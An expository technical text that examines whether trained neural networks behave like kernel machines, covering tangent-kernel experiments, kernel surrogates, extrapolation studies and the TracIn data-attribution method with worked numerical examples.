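Early experiments mostly supported the view that a wide network's kernel stays nearly frozen during training. Jacot and colleagues trained ten randomly initialised ReLU networks at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000, for 200 steps. The kernels of the narrower networks grew noticeably, while those of the wider ones stayed almost fixed. Jacot and colleagues also saw the narrower networks learn faster and suggested the growing kernel as a possible reason, since a larger kernel has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The running example also speeds up because its kernel grows.

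Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and varied the width n. The relative change in the tangent kernel during training fell roughly as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n bound they proved. The gap between the initial tangent kernel and its infinite-width limit falls only as 1/√n, so in a wide but finite network the random initial weights affect the kernel more than training does. In their tests, the initial tangent kernel predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

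Lee and colleagues' largest test used a residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer and all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with squared loss and momentum. The network and its linearised version had similar outputs, losses and accuracies throughout training. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in this regime. They also found that the gap between the two models grows with the size of the data set, so a width that is enough for a few hundred examples may be too small for millions.

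Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, reached a different conclusion for networks trained in the usual way. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and compared the tangent kernels at different times. Their kernel distance treats each kernel matrix as one long vector and equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

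distance = 1 − Tr(K K′ᵀ) / √(Tr(K Kᵀ) Tr(K′ K′ᵀ))

The measure ignores overall scale. In the running example, the initial and final kernels are 0.34 apart on the training inputs. Without the intercept, the kernel would still grow more than eightfold but keep the same shape, so the distance would be zero.

In ResNet20, the kernel changed rapidly at first, then at a slow, steady rate. Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made very early ended in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between them. For copies made after two or three epochs, the barrier had almost disappeared. The kernel slowed down over the same period, and Fort and colleagues linked the two changes. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same slowdown, so it wasn't just an effect of lowering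 the learning rate late in training.

To find out whether the changes in the kernel improved performance, they trained the full network up to some epoch, then linearised it and trained only the linearised model. Linearising at the start corresponds to the frozen kernel. Waiting three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the frozen kernel's. Waiting 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the run, was enough to match the fully trained network.

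The last result is weaker evidence about the kernel than it may appear, because the linearised model starts from the partly trained network's predictions and only adds a correction. The experiment also favoured the linearised model by stopping its training at the point of lowest test error. Neither caveat weakens the finding about the initial kernel, which did badly even with this favourable stopping point.

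High learning rates don't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, where gradient flow should be a good approximation. It still beat the linearised model if the switch came in the first few epochs, but not after that. This suggests that limited width is part of the cause, and Lee and colleagues' network was unusually wide. In later experiments, Guo and colleagues found that the tangent kernel became more organised by class during training. Its agreement with a kernel built from the labels alone tracked training progress across architectures.

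### Replacing the network with a kernel machine

Even if the kernel changes a lot during training, the final tangent kernel might contain enough information to reconstruct the trained network's predictions. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by using simpler surrogate models to stand in for the network. After training a classifier, they computed a kernel from its final gradients and fitted a new kernel machine to the same training labels. The surrogate has constant coefficients and a constant bias for each class, so it satisfies the strict definition of a kernel machine once the kernel is given.

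The full tangent kernel of a classifier with C classes has C² entries for each pair of inputs. Engel and colleagues kept only the dot products between gradients of the same class score, added them up and divided by the lengths of the two inputs' gradients. The resulting "trace NTK" equals 1 for identical inputs. To judge each surrogate, they computed Kendall's rank correlation across test inputs between the surrogate's probability for the correct class and the network's. A value of 1 means both models rank all the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

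Across eight combinations of network and data set, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Ignoring ties, 0.70 means that the two models put 85% of all pairs of test inputs in the same order. Any two accurate classifiers trained on the same labels would probably agree to some extent, so comparing correlations between kernels is more informative than looking at the size of any one correlation. The table compares kernels for ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

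| Kernel, from the final network | ResNet18: correlation | ResNet18: accuracy gap (points) | BERT-base: correlation | BERT-base: accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.809 | +0.1 |
| Trace NTK, not divided by lengths | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Trace NTK, compressed gradients | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.800 | +0.1 |
| Last hidden layer only | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.52 | −0.1 |

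All these surrogates come within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, but they differ widely in how well they reproduce its individual predictions. Earlier studies that judged final kernels by accuracy alone therefore used too weak a test. The unnormalised version, which does not divide by the gradient lengths, is closest to the kernel in Domingos's formula, but it did clearly worse than the normalised one on both networks.

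The compressed version randomly projects each gradient down to 10,240 numbers before taking dot products. This cut the computation time for ResNet18 from 389 hours to just over one hour.

A surrogate also gives attribution scores, because its output is a sum with one term per training example. Engel and colleagues found that no small group of examples dominated this sum in any of the cases they plotted. They conclude that showing users only the few highest-scoring training images can mislead them. But the surrogate's coefficients come from a new fit, not from the network's training, so the scores describe how the surrogate combines the examples. Like the shares at a stationary point, they aren't the contributions in the path-kernel formula.

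Some uses of attribution need a kernel that measures similarity well, but don't need the surrogate built on it to be faithful to the network. Engel and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, so that the trained network would assign that class to any image with the square. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With the unnormalised trace NTK, 99.99% of the flagged images were poisoned, and the method caught 99.97% of all poisoned images, even though the surrogate built on the same kernel had a rank correlation with the network of only 0.125 on poisoned images.

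*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of final kernels and networks on 121 classification data sets, most of them small. Kernel ridge regression with the final tangent kernel averaged 85.13%, compared with 82.70% for the infinite-width NTK and 79.37% for an ordinary network. The comparison is uneven because the final kernel's figure is the best test accuracy over a grid of settings. The paper cites several earlier studies in which the final kernel also matched or beat its network, including one by Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan.

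They explain the result by splitting training into two phases. Once the tangent kernel stops changing, further training only adds a kernel machine, with the final kernel, to the predictions the network made at that point. In their experiments, fitting the kernel machine to the targets from scratch worked better than using it to correct the network's predictions. They therefore tried training the kernel directly, adjusting the weights to minimise an estimate of the error that ridge regression with the resulting tangent kernel will make on new data. This method never uses the network's own output. It raised the average accuracy to 85.45%. They leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

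A kernel classifier that is more accurate than the network does not show that the network is a kernel machine. If the average accuracies of two classifiers differ by 5.8 points, they must disagree on at least 5.8% of cases on average, and usually more. The results are good evidence that training puts useful information into the tangent kernel, but not that the network computes its predictions from that kernel in the way ridge regression does.

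### Does deep learning rely on predefined features?

Domingos argued that his theorem casts doubt on the common explanation that deep learning succeeds because it discovers new representations of the data, whereas older methods rely on features that someone chose in advance. The dot products in the formula are between gradients of a function that the designer fixed before training. On this account, deep learning also uses predefined features, and gradient descent only selects some of them for the kernel. Guo and colleagues repeat the argument, although they also describe the kernel as changing during training and depending on the data.

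The main objection is that the gradient depends on the weights as well as the input. In the running example, the features of an input x are (vx, ux, 1). The designer fixes this expression, but training determines u and v. An ordinary hidden unit, max(0, w · x), also has a fixed form and learned weights, and people usually mean such units when they talk about a learned representation. If "predefined" covers any feature whose formula exists before training, then no model with a fixed architecture could learn a representation, and the claim is not specific to deep learning. If "predefined" means that the features themselves are known before training, the claim is true only when the kernel stays frozen.

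A model with two inputs shows the difference. Let f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), with all three weights starting at the same small positive value. Its tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = v²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(u₁x₁′ + u₂x₂′)

At the start, this kernel treats the two inputs alike. If we train the model by gradient flow on the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1) with target 0, the weight u₂ goes to zero, while u₁ and v approach 1. The final kernel is close to 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, so it gives the first input twice the weight of the second. Swapping the two targets would give the second input twice the weight instead, so the final kernel can't be predicted without knowing the targets.

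One version of Domingos's claim still holds. The gradients at every possible setting of the weights form an enormous collection of features. The architecture fixes this collection, and gradient descent can't go outside it, which limits what a network can learn. But choosing features from the collection on the basis of the labels is a way of learning a representation. Domingos allows for learned kernels, so the formula doesn't commit him to predefined ones.

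The path-kernel formula holds whether or not the kernel changes during training. In the widened running example, it is exact both with one pair of weights, where the coefficient on xx′ grows more than eightfold, and with 1,000 pairs, where the coefficient changes by less than 1%. *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* places networks on a scale from "lazy", where hidden features barely move, to "rich", where they change substantially. Because the formula holds across the whole scale, it can't show where a given network lies on it. That requires measuring the kernel and testing whether its changes improve predictions.

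Such tests don't all favour learned features. On Schwab and colleagues' 121 data sets, the infinite-width NTK, which learns no features, did better than the ordinary network and only 2.4 points worse than the final kernel. In a short study, *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) found no benefit from training the kernel. He fitted regressions with the tangent kernel of a small image network, using 1,000 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. With random weights, the network was right half the time, but the regression on its kernel was 99% accurate, and training the network didn't improve the regression.

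Telling a 1 from a 7 is easy, and many methods do it well. Calder's second experiment was harder, separating birds from cats in CIFAR-10, and there training even made the kernel regression worse. However, he had added two new layers to ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large data set, and computed the kernel only from the new layers' gradients. These layers started with random weights, but their inputs were features that ResNet-50 had already learned.

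## Memory, extrapolation and experiments with path kernels

Domingos also concluded from the formula that a network's weights store its training examples, and that networks fail away from their training data for the same reason kernel estimators do. The algebra is enough to test the first claim, but testing the second also requires experiments, which so far have mostly used small networks.

### Weights as a superposition of examples

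Domingos describes a trained network's weights as a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradient. On this view, running the network matches the query with all the examples at once, whereas a kernel machine matches it with them one by one. Storage and time per query therefore do not grow with the number of examples. He adds that this helps explain why networks often seem to memorise and replay whole training examples.

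The claim starts from an exact equation. Adding up the steps of gradient descent gives

θ_K = θ₀ − η Σₖ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(k) ∇f_k(xᵢ)

where ∇f_k is the output gradient at the weights from step k. The trained weights are the initial weights plus a sum of training gradients, each scaled by a loss derivative and taken at a particular moment. Unlike the formula for predictions, this equation has no remainder, however large the steps are.

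Under gradient flow, the sum over steps becomes an integral. The table splits up the weights of the running example, f(x) = uvx + c, trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1. The sums use unrounded values.

| | u | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Added by (1, 2) | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.970 |
| Added by (−1, 0) | 0.068 | 0.068 | −0.105 |
| Trained weights | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.865 |

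Filling in the middle rows requires a record of the training run, because the last row alone doesn't determine them. If training continues to a perfect fit, u, v and c all end at 1 for any two distinct points on the line y = x + 1. Training on (0, 1) and (3, 4) therefore gives the same weights as training on (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and nobody could tell from those weights which pair was used. Larger networks can retain much more about their data, and some do reproduce training examples. But the equation also holds for a line fitted to a million points, which memorises none of them, so it can't explain why some networks memorise.

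The idea that the network matches the query with its stored examples has a similar problem. Domingos's description is literally true of a linear model, because the gradient at each input never changes and the dot product of the query's gradient with the summed training gradients gives exactly the change in the prediction. In a nonlinear model, the path-kernel formula compares each training gradient with the query's gradient at the same moment of training, but someone with only the trained weights can compute only the query's final gradient. At x = 2 in the running example, the dot product of that final gradient with the total change in the weights is 3.13, but training changed the prediction by 2.38.

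If the last layer is linear, there is another way to get the prediction from the final gradient. The output's gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the layer's input. As Courtois and colleagues point out, the network's output is then the dot product of the full gradient with a vector that contains the last layer's weights and zeros elsewhere. With v as the last layer, the running example gives (vx, ux, 1) · (0, v, c) = uvx + c. However, this vector contains trained weights, not training examples.

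Courtois et al. and Guo et al. each trained support vector machines on the final gradients of small two-class networks and found that a flat boundary in gradient space separated the classes. For the same reason, any network with a linear last layer and perfect accuracy must produce this result, so it isn't evidence that the network retrieves examples.

### Does the kernel fade with distance?

The accuracy of deep networks can drop quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example. Domingos argues that we should expect this brittleness from kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces.

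The expectation holds for kernels that fade with distance. In the running example, a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel (γ = 1) and no bias that fits both training points exactly predicts 0.74 at x = 2 and less than a millionth at x = 5. The line through the points gives 3 and 6. Far from the data, every kernel value is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the bias. The problem is worse in high dimensions, because most queries have few training examples nearby.

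A tangent kernel doesn't have to shrink as the query moves away from the training data. In the running example it is 2pxx′ + 1, where p is the slope, so for a fixed training input it grows linearly with the query. Once the model fits both points perfectly, it predicts 1,001 at x = 1,000, which is correct if the data follow the line. If they follow a curve, the error may grow without limit. The path-kernel formula gives the model's prediction exactly in both cases.

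Domingos's own example of a sine wave also weakens the inference. The wave's maxima have the same gradient however far apart they are, so the path kernel doesn't measure distance from the nearest training example. To predict failure from the formula, we would need to know how a particular trained network's kernel behaves away from its training data.

### Learning a rule from examples

Courtois and colleagues studied tasks with a simple underlying rule that a network could learn and apply to any input. In the easiest task, the network had to separate 1,024 points in the plane, some on a circle of radius 1 and the others within 0.5 of its centre. A network with two hidden layers of ten units, 151 weights in total, classified them all correctly and put the boundary near a radius of 0.75. A network of the same design reached 99.80% accuracy on points on either side of a straight line.

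A more demanding task used sequences of 64 digits, two of them ones and the rest zeros. The network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the two ones. Euclidean distance predicts the labels poorly, because two sequences at the same distance from a third can have different labels. After training on 1,024 sequences, a network of the same design classified all 2,016 possible sequences correctly. With more than two ones, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set, but switching to the Adam optimiser solved the problem.

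In their main test, the network receives an image of a shape's outline and has to fill in the interior. A simple rule solves this task by counting the boundary pixels passed so far along each row and filling in wherever the count is odd. A sufficiently deep network can implement this rule exactly.

They trained a U-Net, a common design for image-to-image tasks, for 150 passes through 10,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels. The predicted and true shapes overlapped by 99.80%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The network also filled in some difficult new shapes perfectly. But the overlap was only 51% on one even more complex shape, so the network had not learned the counting rule.

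Courtois and colleagues interpret this failure as support for Domingos, arguing that a network guided by comparison with known examples has no reason to succeed on a very different one. However, computing the kernel for the U-Net was too demanding, so they couldn't check whether the failed shape had unusually low kernel values with the training shapes. A single failure also has many other possible explanations.

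Their one-dimensional version of the task is more informative. The network receives 128 zeros and ones and has to output, at every position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. They designed a convolutional network that could represent this rule exactly and trained it on 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁴ sequences that contain ten ones. The network learned the rule when its layers had a width of at least eight. Its error on 100,000 sequences with twenty ones was 10⁻⁷.

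Small changes to the network removed this ability. A width of two is enough to represent the rule, but at widths below eight the network never learned it unless training started very close to the solution. Enlarging one convolution filter prevented it from learning the rule at any width. A much bigger version with extra convolutions learned an approximation, with an error of about 10⁻³ on sequences with ten ones and 10⁻² on those with twenty.

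The paper concludes that a network learns only from similarity, with no guarantee of perfect extrapolation. These experiments support the claim about extrapolation. But some of the networks did extrapolate, depending on their width, architecture or optimiser. The general formula doesn't distinguish the networks that extrapolated from those that didn't.

### Confidence far from the data

Bell and colleagues examined how a kernel behaves away from the training points. They drew 1,000 points for each of three classes from Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify them. They then computed the exact path kernel, their version of the path kernel for finite training steps, and used it in a Gaussian process, which gives every prediction a standard deviation.

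With a Gaussian kernel, this standard deviation rises away from the data, because the training points give little information there. With the exact path kernel, it fell in most directions away from the data, and the kernel values rose. Bell and colleagues also refitted the kernel machine's coefficients with a support vector machine, and the refitted model's predictions stayed highly confident in regions far from any training point.

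The running example is an extreme case of the same behaviour. A Gaussian process with the path kernel 0.925xx′ + 1 allows only straight lines, and two exact observations determine a line, so its standard deviation is zero at every x. In the three-class experiment, some of the confidence may have come from converting scores into probabilities. Bell and colleagues measured the spread of the probabilities, which move close to 0 or 1 when the scores are large.

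These results show a different kind of brittleness from the one Domingos's argument predicts. This estimator keeps making confident predictions far from the data, and they may be wrong, whereas an estimator with a fading kernel returns to its bias there.

The kernel values of individual training points didn't follow Euclidean distance from the query either. Some points near the boundaries between classes had slightly more weight than others in their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the last part of training, when most points are already classified correctly and the few remaining errors produce most of the gradient.

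### Similarity between gradients

Similarity between gradients might predict extrapolation better than distance in input space does. Guo and colleagues measured this similarity with a normalised tangent kernel, which divides the dot product of two gradients by the product of their lengths. They fitted one small network to a sine curve and another to a square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1. Nearby inputs had similar gradients for the sine curve, but for the square wave, two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a jump could have very different gradients.

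The kernel also changed during classification training. In a task with one class on a circle and the other on a disk inside it, the similarity between the centre of the disk and a point in the same class quickly approached 1. For the tested points in the other class, it fell towards zero and sometimes below. This happened with stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, although momentum separated the classes fastest.

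Guo and colleagues used small convolutional networks to compare 100 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 100 from CIFAR-10. Before training, the similarities between images had no clear class structure. After training, they were high within classes and close to zero between classes.

Researchers measure this structure with centred kernel alignment, which compares the kernel matrix with a matrix built from the labels alone. The label matrix might, for instance, have 1 for each pair of images in the same class and 0 for all other pairs. Centring subtracts the row and column averages from each matrix. The alignment is then the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, the same cosine that appears in Fort and colleagues' kernel distance.

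Guo and colleagues report that this alignment correlates with final accuracy across architectures. The correlation is only weak evidence that alignment causes good generalisation, because alignment and accuracy usually both rise as a network learns to fit its labels.

Further experiments used inputs unlike the training data. The gradients of a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 formed clear clusters for those digits but not for 5 to 9. Another network, trained on all ten handwritten digits, received printed digits and letters. Its gradients for the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to those for every digit. For printed digits, classes with higher similarity to their handwritten counterparts tended to have higher accuracy.

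The test with printed digits is the most relevant of these, because a letter has no correct answer among ten digits and there is little reason to expect a network to separate classes it has never seen. Accuracy was relatively high for seven of the printed digits and poor for 6, 7 and 9. This fits the idea that gradient similarity helps a network generalise, but it doesn't support the claim that networks are generally unable to extrapolate.

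### Directions that training never reaches

The clearest mechanism for a failure of extrapolation comes from a much smaller experiment in the same paper. Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 at 100 inputs between 0 and 1.98, using a network with six ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, x − bⱼ)

Unit j is active only when x is above its threshold bⱼ. In one run, all six thresholds started at 1, so every unit was active for some training inputs and could learn from them. In the other run, one threshold started at 2. That unit was inactive for the whole training set, so its gradient was zero and its two weights kept their initial values. For x > 2, it becomes active and adds a₆(x − 2) to the prediction, although no training example influenced a₆. In the path-kernel formula, this term belongs to the initial model f₀.

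To detect such cases, they compared the number of linearly independent gradients (the rank) in the training set with the number after adding the test inputs. In the run with the inactive unit, adding the test inputs raised the rank, and the test loss also stayed higher. In the other run, the rank did not change, and the test loss fell steadily.

A rank gap indicates one cause of failure, but a model without one can still extrapolate badly. Suppose we train the running example on (1, 1) and (−1, 1), two points from the curve y = x². The gradient at any other input is a combination of the two training gradients, so there is no gap. But the model learns the flat line y = 1 and predicts 1 at x = 5, where the correct value is 25.

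A rank gap doesn't imply failure either. If a network has many more weights than training gradients, the gradient at almost any new input raises the rank, even an ordinary test image on which the network does well. A practical test would have to measure how much of the new input's gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. Guo and colleagues measured the rank gap only for the six-unit network and used kernel similarity for the images.

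They also prove that, with squared loss and small steps, the error that remains once training has settled lies close to the kernel's null space, the set of functions that the kernel cannot learn. They conclude that generalisation error comes mainly from the parts of the target that the kernel can't represent.

The proof, however, uses the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, while actual training uses a finite set of examples. With the two points from y = x², the remaining error is x² − 1. If inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, this error averages 1/3, so raising the intercept would reduce the expected loss. The kernel can represent that change, but training won't make it because the error is already zero at both training points. The theorem therefore leaves out the usual difficulty of generalisation, which is that the training data may not determine which of the functions the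 model can learn is the right one.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Bell and colleagues compute the exact path kernel by averaging the query's gradient over several points along each training step. They report that 100 points per step reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision on the three-class problem.

Their larger test used a convolutional ReLU network trained on MNIST by full-batch gradient descent, with the weights saved at every step. Using a single evaluation per step, which amounts to a finite-step version of Domingos's formula, gave a noticeably inaccurate match. They also tried 10 points per step and then 200, which gave a close match. They present the comparison in plots, without error figures.

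In the ten-step run of the running example, evaluating the query's gradient only at the start of each step leaves an error of 0.081 at x = 2. Evaluating it at evenly spaced points in each step, including the start, reduces the error to 0.008 with 10 points per step and 0.0004 with 200.

The algorithm takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and ten classes, each step needs 600,000 training gradients, one for each output on each image, plus 2,000 gradients for each query if there are 200 integration points.

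Bell and colleagues don't give run times or the number of weights in their networks, but Guo and colleagues describe the layers of their MNIST network, which has about 98,000 weights if its filters cover 3 × 3 pixels. At four bytes per number, the 600,000 gradients for a single step would fill about 236 gigabytes. A program can process the gradients in batches and discard them, but it has to compute them again at the next step.

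Attributing one prediction takes less computation than computing the whole kernel. With cross-entropy loss, each training example requires only the gradient of its own loss. With random batches, only the examples in the current batch contribute at each step. Attribution then requires about as many training gradients as the original run did, but the program has to keep them separate instead of summing them.

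*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) applied a later version of the exact path kernel to MNIST, to the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and to CIFAR. On MNIST and CIFAR, relatively few directions in weight space accounted for 95% of the variation in the gradients. If this holds for larger networks, a program could store the gradients in compressed form.

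These networks are small by practical standards. Courtois and colleagues used a network with 151 weights in their circle experiment, and they describe networks in use as having millions or billions. A billion weights is about 10,000 times the number in Guo and colleagues' MNIST network. Engel and colleagues needed 389 hours to compute ResNet18's uncompressed kernel at a single setting of the weights. At that rate, 100 settings would take more than four years.

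Saving the weights from every step is a further obstacle. For a network with a billion weights, each copy takes 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill 400 terabytes. Saving only 100 copies would reduce this to 400 gigabytes, but the calculation would omit the path between them.

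## TracIn as a sum along the training path

TracIn is a method for scoring the influence of training examples. It can work from checkpoints, which many training programs save at regular intervals, whereas few people save the weights from every step of a long run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the Google paper that introduced TracIn in February 2020, starts from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points as an integral of its gradient along a path between them. In the paper, the function is the loss on one query and the path is the training run. Domingos's paper appeared nine months later, so the path kernel played no part in TracIn's design, but it added a further rationale by relating the same kind of dot products to kernel machines.

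### From single steps to a score

The idealised score assumes that each training step uses one example. Write ℓₜ(z) for the loss on a labelled query z just before step t. The score of training example zᵢ is the total fall in that loss over the steps that used zᵢ:

Ideal(zᵢ, z) = Σₜ [ℓₜ(z) − ℓₜ₊₁(z)]

The paper calls an example with a positive score a proponent and one with a negative score an opponent. Each training step uses exactly one example, so the intermediate losses cancel and the scores add up to exactly the initial loss minus the final loss, however large the steps are.

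Suppose the two-weight model f(x) = wx + c starts from zero and trains alternately on two copies of the example (2, 3), with learning rate 0.1. The query is x = 1 with target 1.8, the value that the trained model reaches. Every step halves the remaining error, so the query's loss falls from 1.62 to 0.405, then to 0.101, and so on. Over the whole run, the copy that goes first scores 1.296, the total drop in the query's loss on its steps, and the other scores 0.324. The two scores add up to 1.62, the query's initial loss, but the first copy's score is four times as large only because of the order.

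The idealised score is impractical because someone has to choose the query before training or save the weights at every step. It also doesn't extend to batches of several examples (minibatches), since there is no obvious way to divide one change in loss among them. A first-order approximation solves this problem. For a step on zᵢ alone, the dot product of the loss gradients gives the approximate fall in the query's loss:

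ℓₜ(z) − ℓₜ₊₁(z) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓₜ(z) · ∇ℓₜ(zᵢ)

A minibatch of b examples moves the weights along the average of their gradients. The dot product of the query's gradient with this average is a sum of b terms, so each example in the batch receives

(ηₜ/b) ∇ℓₜ(z) · ∇ℓₜ(zᵢ)

Splitting the change in loss equally would give every example in the batch the same score. As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, these scores couldn't distinguish examples that helped the query from examples that hurt it.

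The approximation's terms no longer add up exactly to the fall in loss. In the example with two copies, it gives 1.62 for the first step, when the loss falls by only 1.215, and it overstates the fall at every later step by a third as well.

### The checkpoint formula as numerical integration

Even the first-order score needs the weights from every step at which training used the example. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only k saved checkpoints:

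Score(zᵢ, z) = Σⱼ ηⱼ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ), with both gradients taken at checkpoint j

The derivation assumes that between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate ηⱼ stays constant. The weights at the time of each visit are unknown, so the derivation uses those from the next checkpoint instead.

The TracInCP formula is a coarse numerical version of the loss path kernel, the integral of ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ) over the training run. It sums the same dot product over checkpoints instead of integrating it over time, and uses the learning rate η as the width of each time interval. One pass through the data in small steps, one example at a time, moves the weights by about −η times the sum of all the loss gradients. Gradient flow on the summed loss moves them that far in time η. TracInCP therefore approximates the integral with rectangles whose heights are the dot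 products at the end of each interval. All training examples have equal coefficients, as they do in the loss path kernel's formula.

We can check the approximation in the running example, f(x) = uvx + c trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1. The query is x = 2 with target 3. Each checkpoint's weight in the table is the length of the interval it represents.

| Checkpoints | Score of (1, 2) | Score of (−1, 0) |
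|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 0.514 | 0.006 |
| One, in the middle | 3.769 | 0.214 |
| Two, at t = 0.5 and 1 | 2.141 | 0.110 |
| Four, evenly spaced | 2.912 | 0.081 |
| Whole path | 3.747 | 0.085 |

The final checkpoint alone misses most of the effect because the loss gradients have nearly vanished by then. Rectangles with heights taken at the end of each interval underestimate the score of (1, 2) for the same reason. The middle checkpoint gives nearly the right score for (1, 2) but overestimates the score of (−1, 0), whose rate of influence rises and falls during the run, by a factor of two and a half.

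*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that users of TracIn typically take between 3 and 20 checkpoints from a part of training where the loss falls steadily. With so few checkpoints, each example is usually visited many times between one and the next, but the formula counts only one visit. The formula also omits the factor 1/b for minibatches of size b. With batches of 1,000 and a checkpoint every 30 passes, it would overstate the contributions by a factor of about 1,000/30, or 33. If this factor is the same for every example, it doesn't change their ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the fall in the query's loss.

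The formula can compare any two labelled examples at each checkpoint, so it also gives scores to examples that training never used. *Simfluence* (2023) calls the quantity at each checkpoint a "hypothetical loss reduction" because it estimates the effect of taking a training step on zᵢ when training was probably using a different example. The score is a contribution only if zᵢ was in the training data and the checkpoints represent the run well.

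### Explaining a loss or an output

TracIn explains a loss, whereas Domingos's formula explains a prediction. To switch from explaining the loss to explaining the prediction, we replace the query's loss gradient ∇ℓ(z) with its output gradient ∇f(x) and reverse the sign. Under half the squared error, the chain rule gives ∇ℓ(z) = (f(x) − y)∇f(x). Unlike the output score, the loss score therefore weights each moment of training by the query's own error at that moment.

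The query x = 2 in the running example shows how much this can matter. The last row uses a different target for this query, 1.5. Negative entries in the loss rows mean that the training example's updates raised the loss.

| Quantity explained at x = 2 | From (1, 2) | From (−1, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the prediction | 2.304 | 0.078 | 2.382 |
| Fall in the loss, target 3 | 3.747 | 0.085 | 3.832 |
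| Fall in the loss, target 1.5 | 0.291 | −0.031 | 0.260 |

The prediction starts at 0.2 and passes 1.5 just before the middle of the run. If the target is 1.5, anything that raises the prediction after that increases the loss. The point (1, 2) first lowers the loss and then raises it, so most of its effect on the loss cancels out. The point (−1, 0) is an opponent because it raises the prediction mostly after the crossing, even though the total rise it causes is the same 0.078 as before.

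The output score explains why the model predicts 2.58 and requires no label for the query. The loss score shows which training examples made the prediction more or less accurate. For a classifier, a user without the correct label can substitute the class the model predicts, but the loss score then explains the model's confidence in that class.

### What the approximations lose

The checkpoint formula compares identical examples at the same weights, so it gives them identical scores regardless of when training visited them. Their idealised scores generally differ, as the two copies of (2, 3) showed, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that they can differ by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* presents ignoring the order as an improvement, since another run would visit the data in a different order. That is reasonable for estimating an example's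 typical influence, but an account of one particular run should include the order.

TracIn's derivation assumes that the optimiser moves the weights along the negative gradient, which Adam doesn't do. Suppose the query's loss gradient is (1, −1) and the training example's is (1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so TracIn scores the example as harmful to the query. If Adam divides the second entry of the training gradient by 4 and leaves the first alone, the example moves the weights along −(1, 0.5). The dot product of (1, 0.5) with the query's gradient is 0.5, so the update helps the query.

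*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) includes this rescaling and Adam's momentum in a path-based score, much as Guo and colleagues did for the path-kernel formula. The TracIn paper says that other optimisers need a different derivation but that the checkpoint formula should keep its form. It applies the plain formula to a house-price model trained with Adam. The example with two gradients shows that using the plain formula with Adam can reverse the sign of a score.

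Rescaling also interferes with random projection, a common way to save memory that Engel and colleagues used to compress gradients. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so it works well with plain TracIn. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) explains that random projection fails for its method of estimating influence under AdamW, a variant of Adam, because the calculation is no longer linear in the examples' gradients. The paper computes the scores from a subset of the weights instead.

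**Restriction to some layers.** The dot product of two gradients is a sum over all the weights, so a user can save time by keeping only the terms from one layer. For a fully connected layer, these terms simplify to a product of two smaller dot products:

(error signal at z · error signal at zᵢ) × (layer input at z · layer input at zᵢ)

The error signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For the last layer, the score compares the two examples' prediction errors and their features in the final hidden layer. It omits the examples' effects on the earlier layers.

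In the running example, treating v and c as the last layer and leaving out u halves the coefficient on xx′ in the tangent kernel. The output contributions at x = 2 become 1.637 for (1, 2) and −0.014 for (−1, 0), so the second has the wrong sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that some attacks on training data are visible in a network's first layer but not in its last.

### The tests from 2020

The TracIn paper tested its approximations on models that are small by current standards. To test the first-order approximation, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978.

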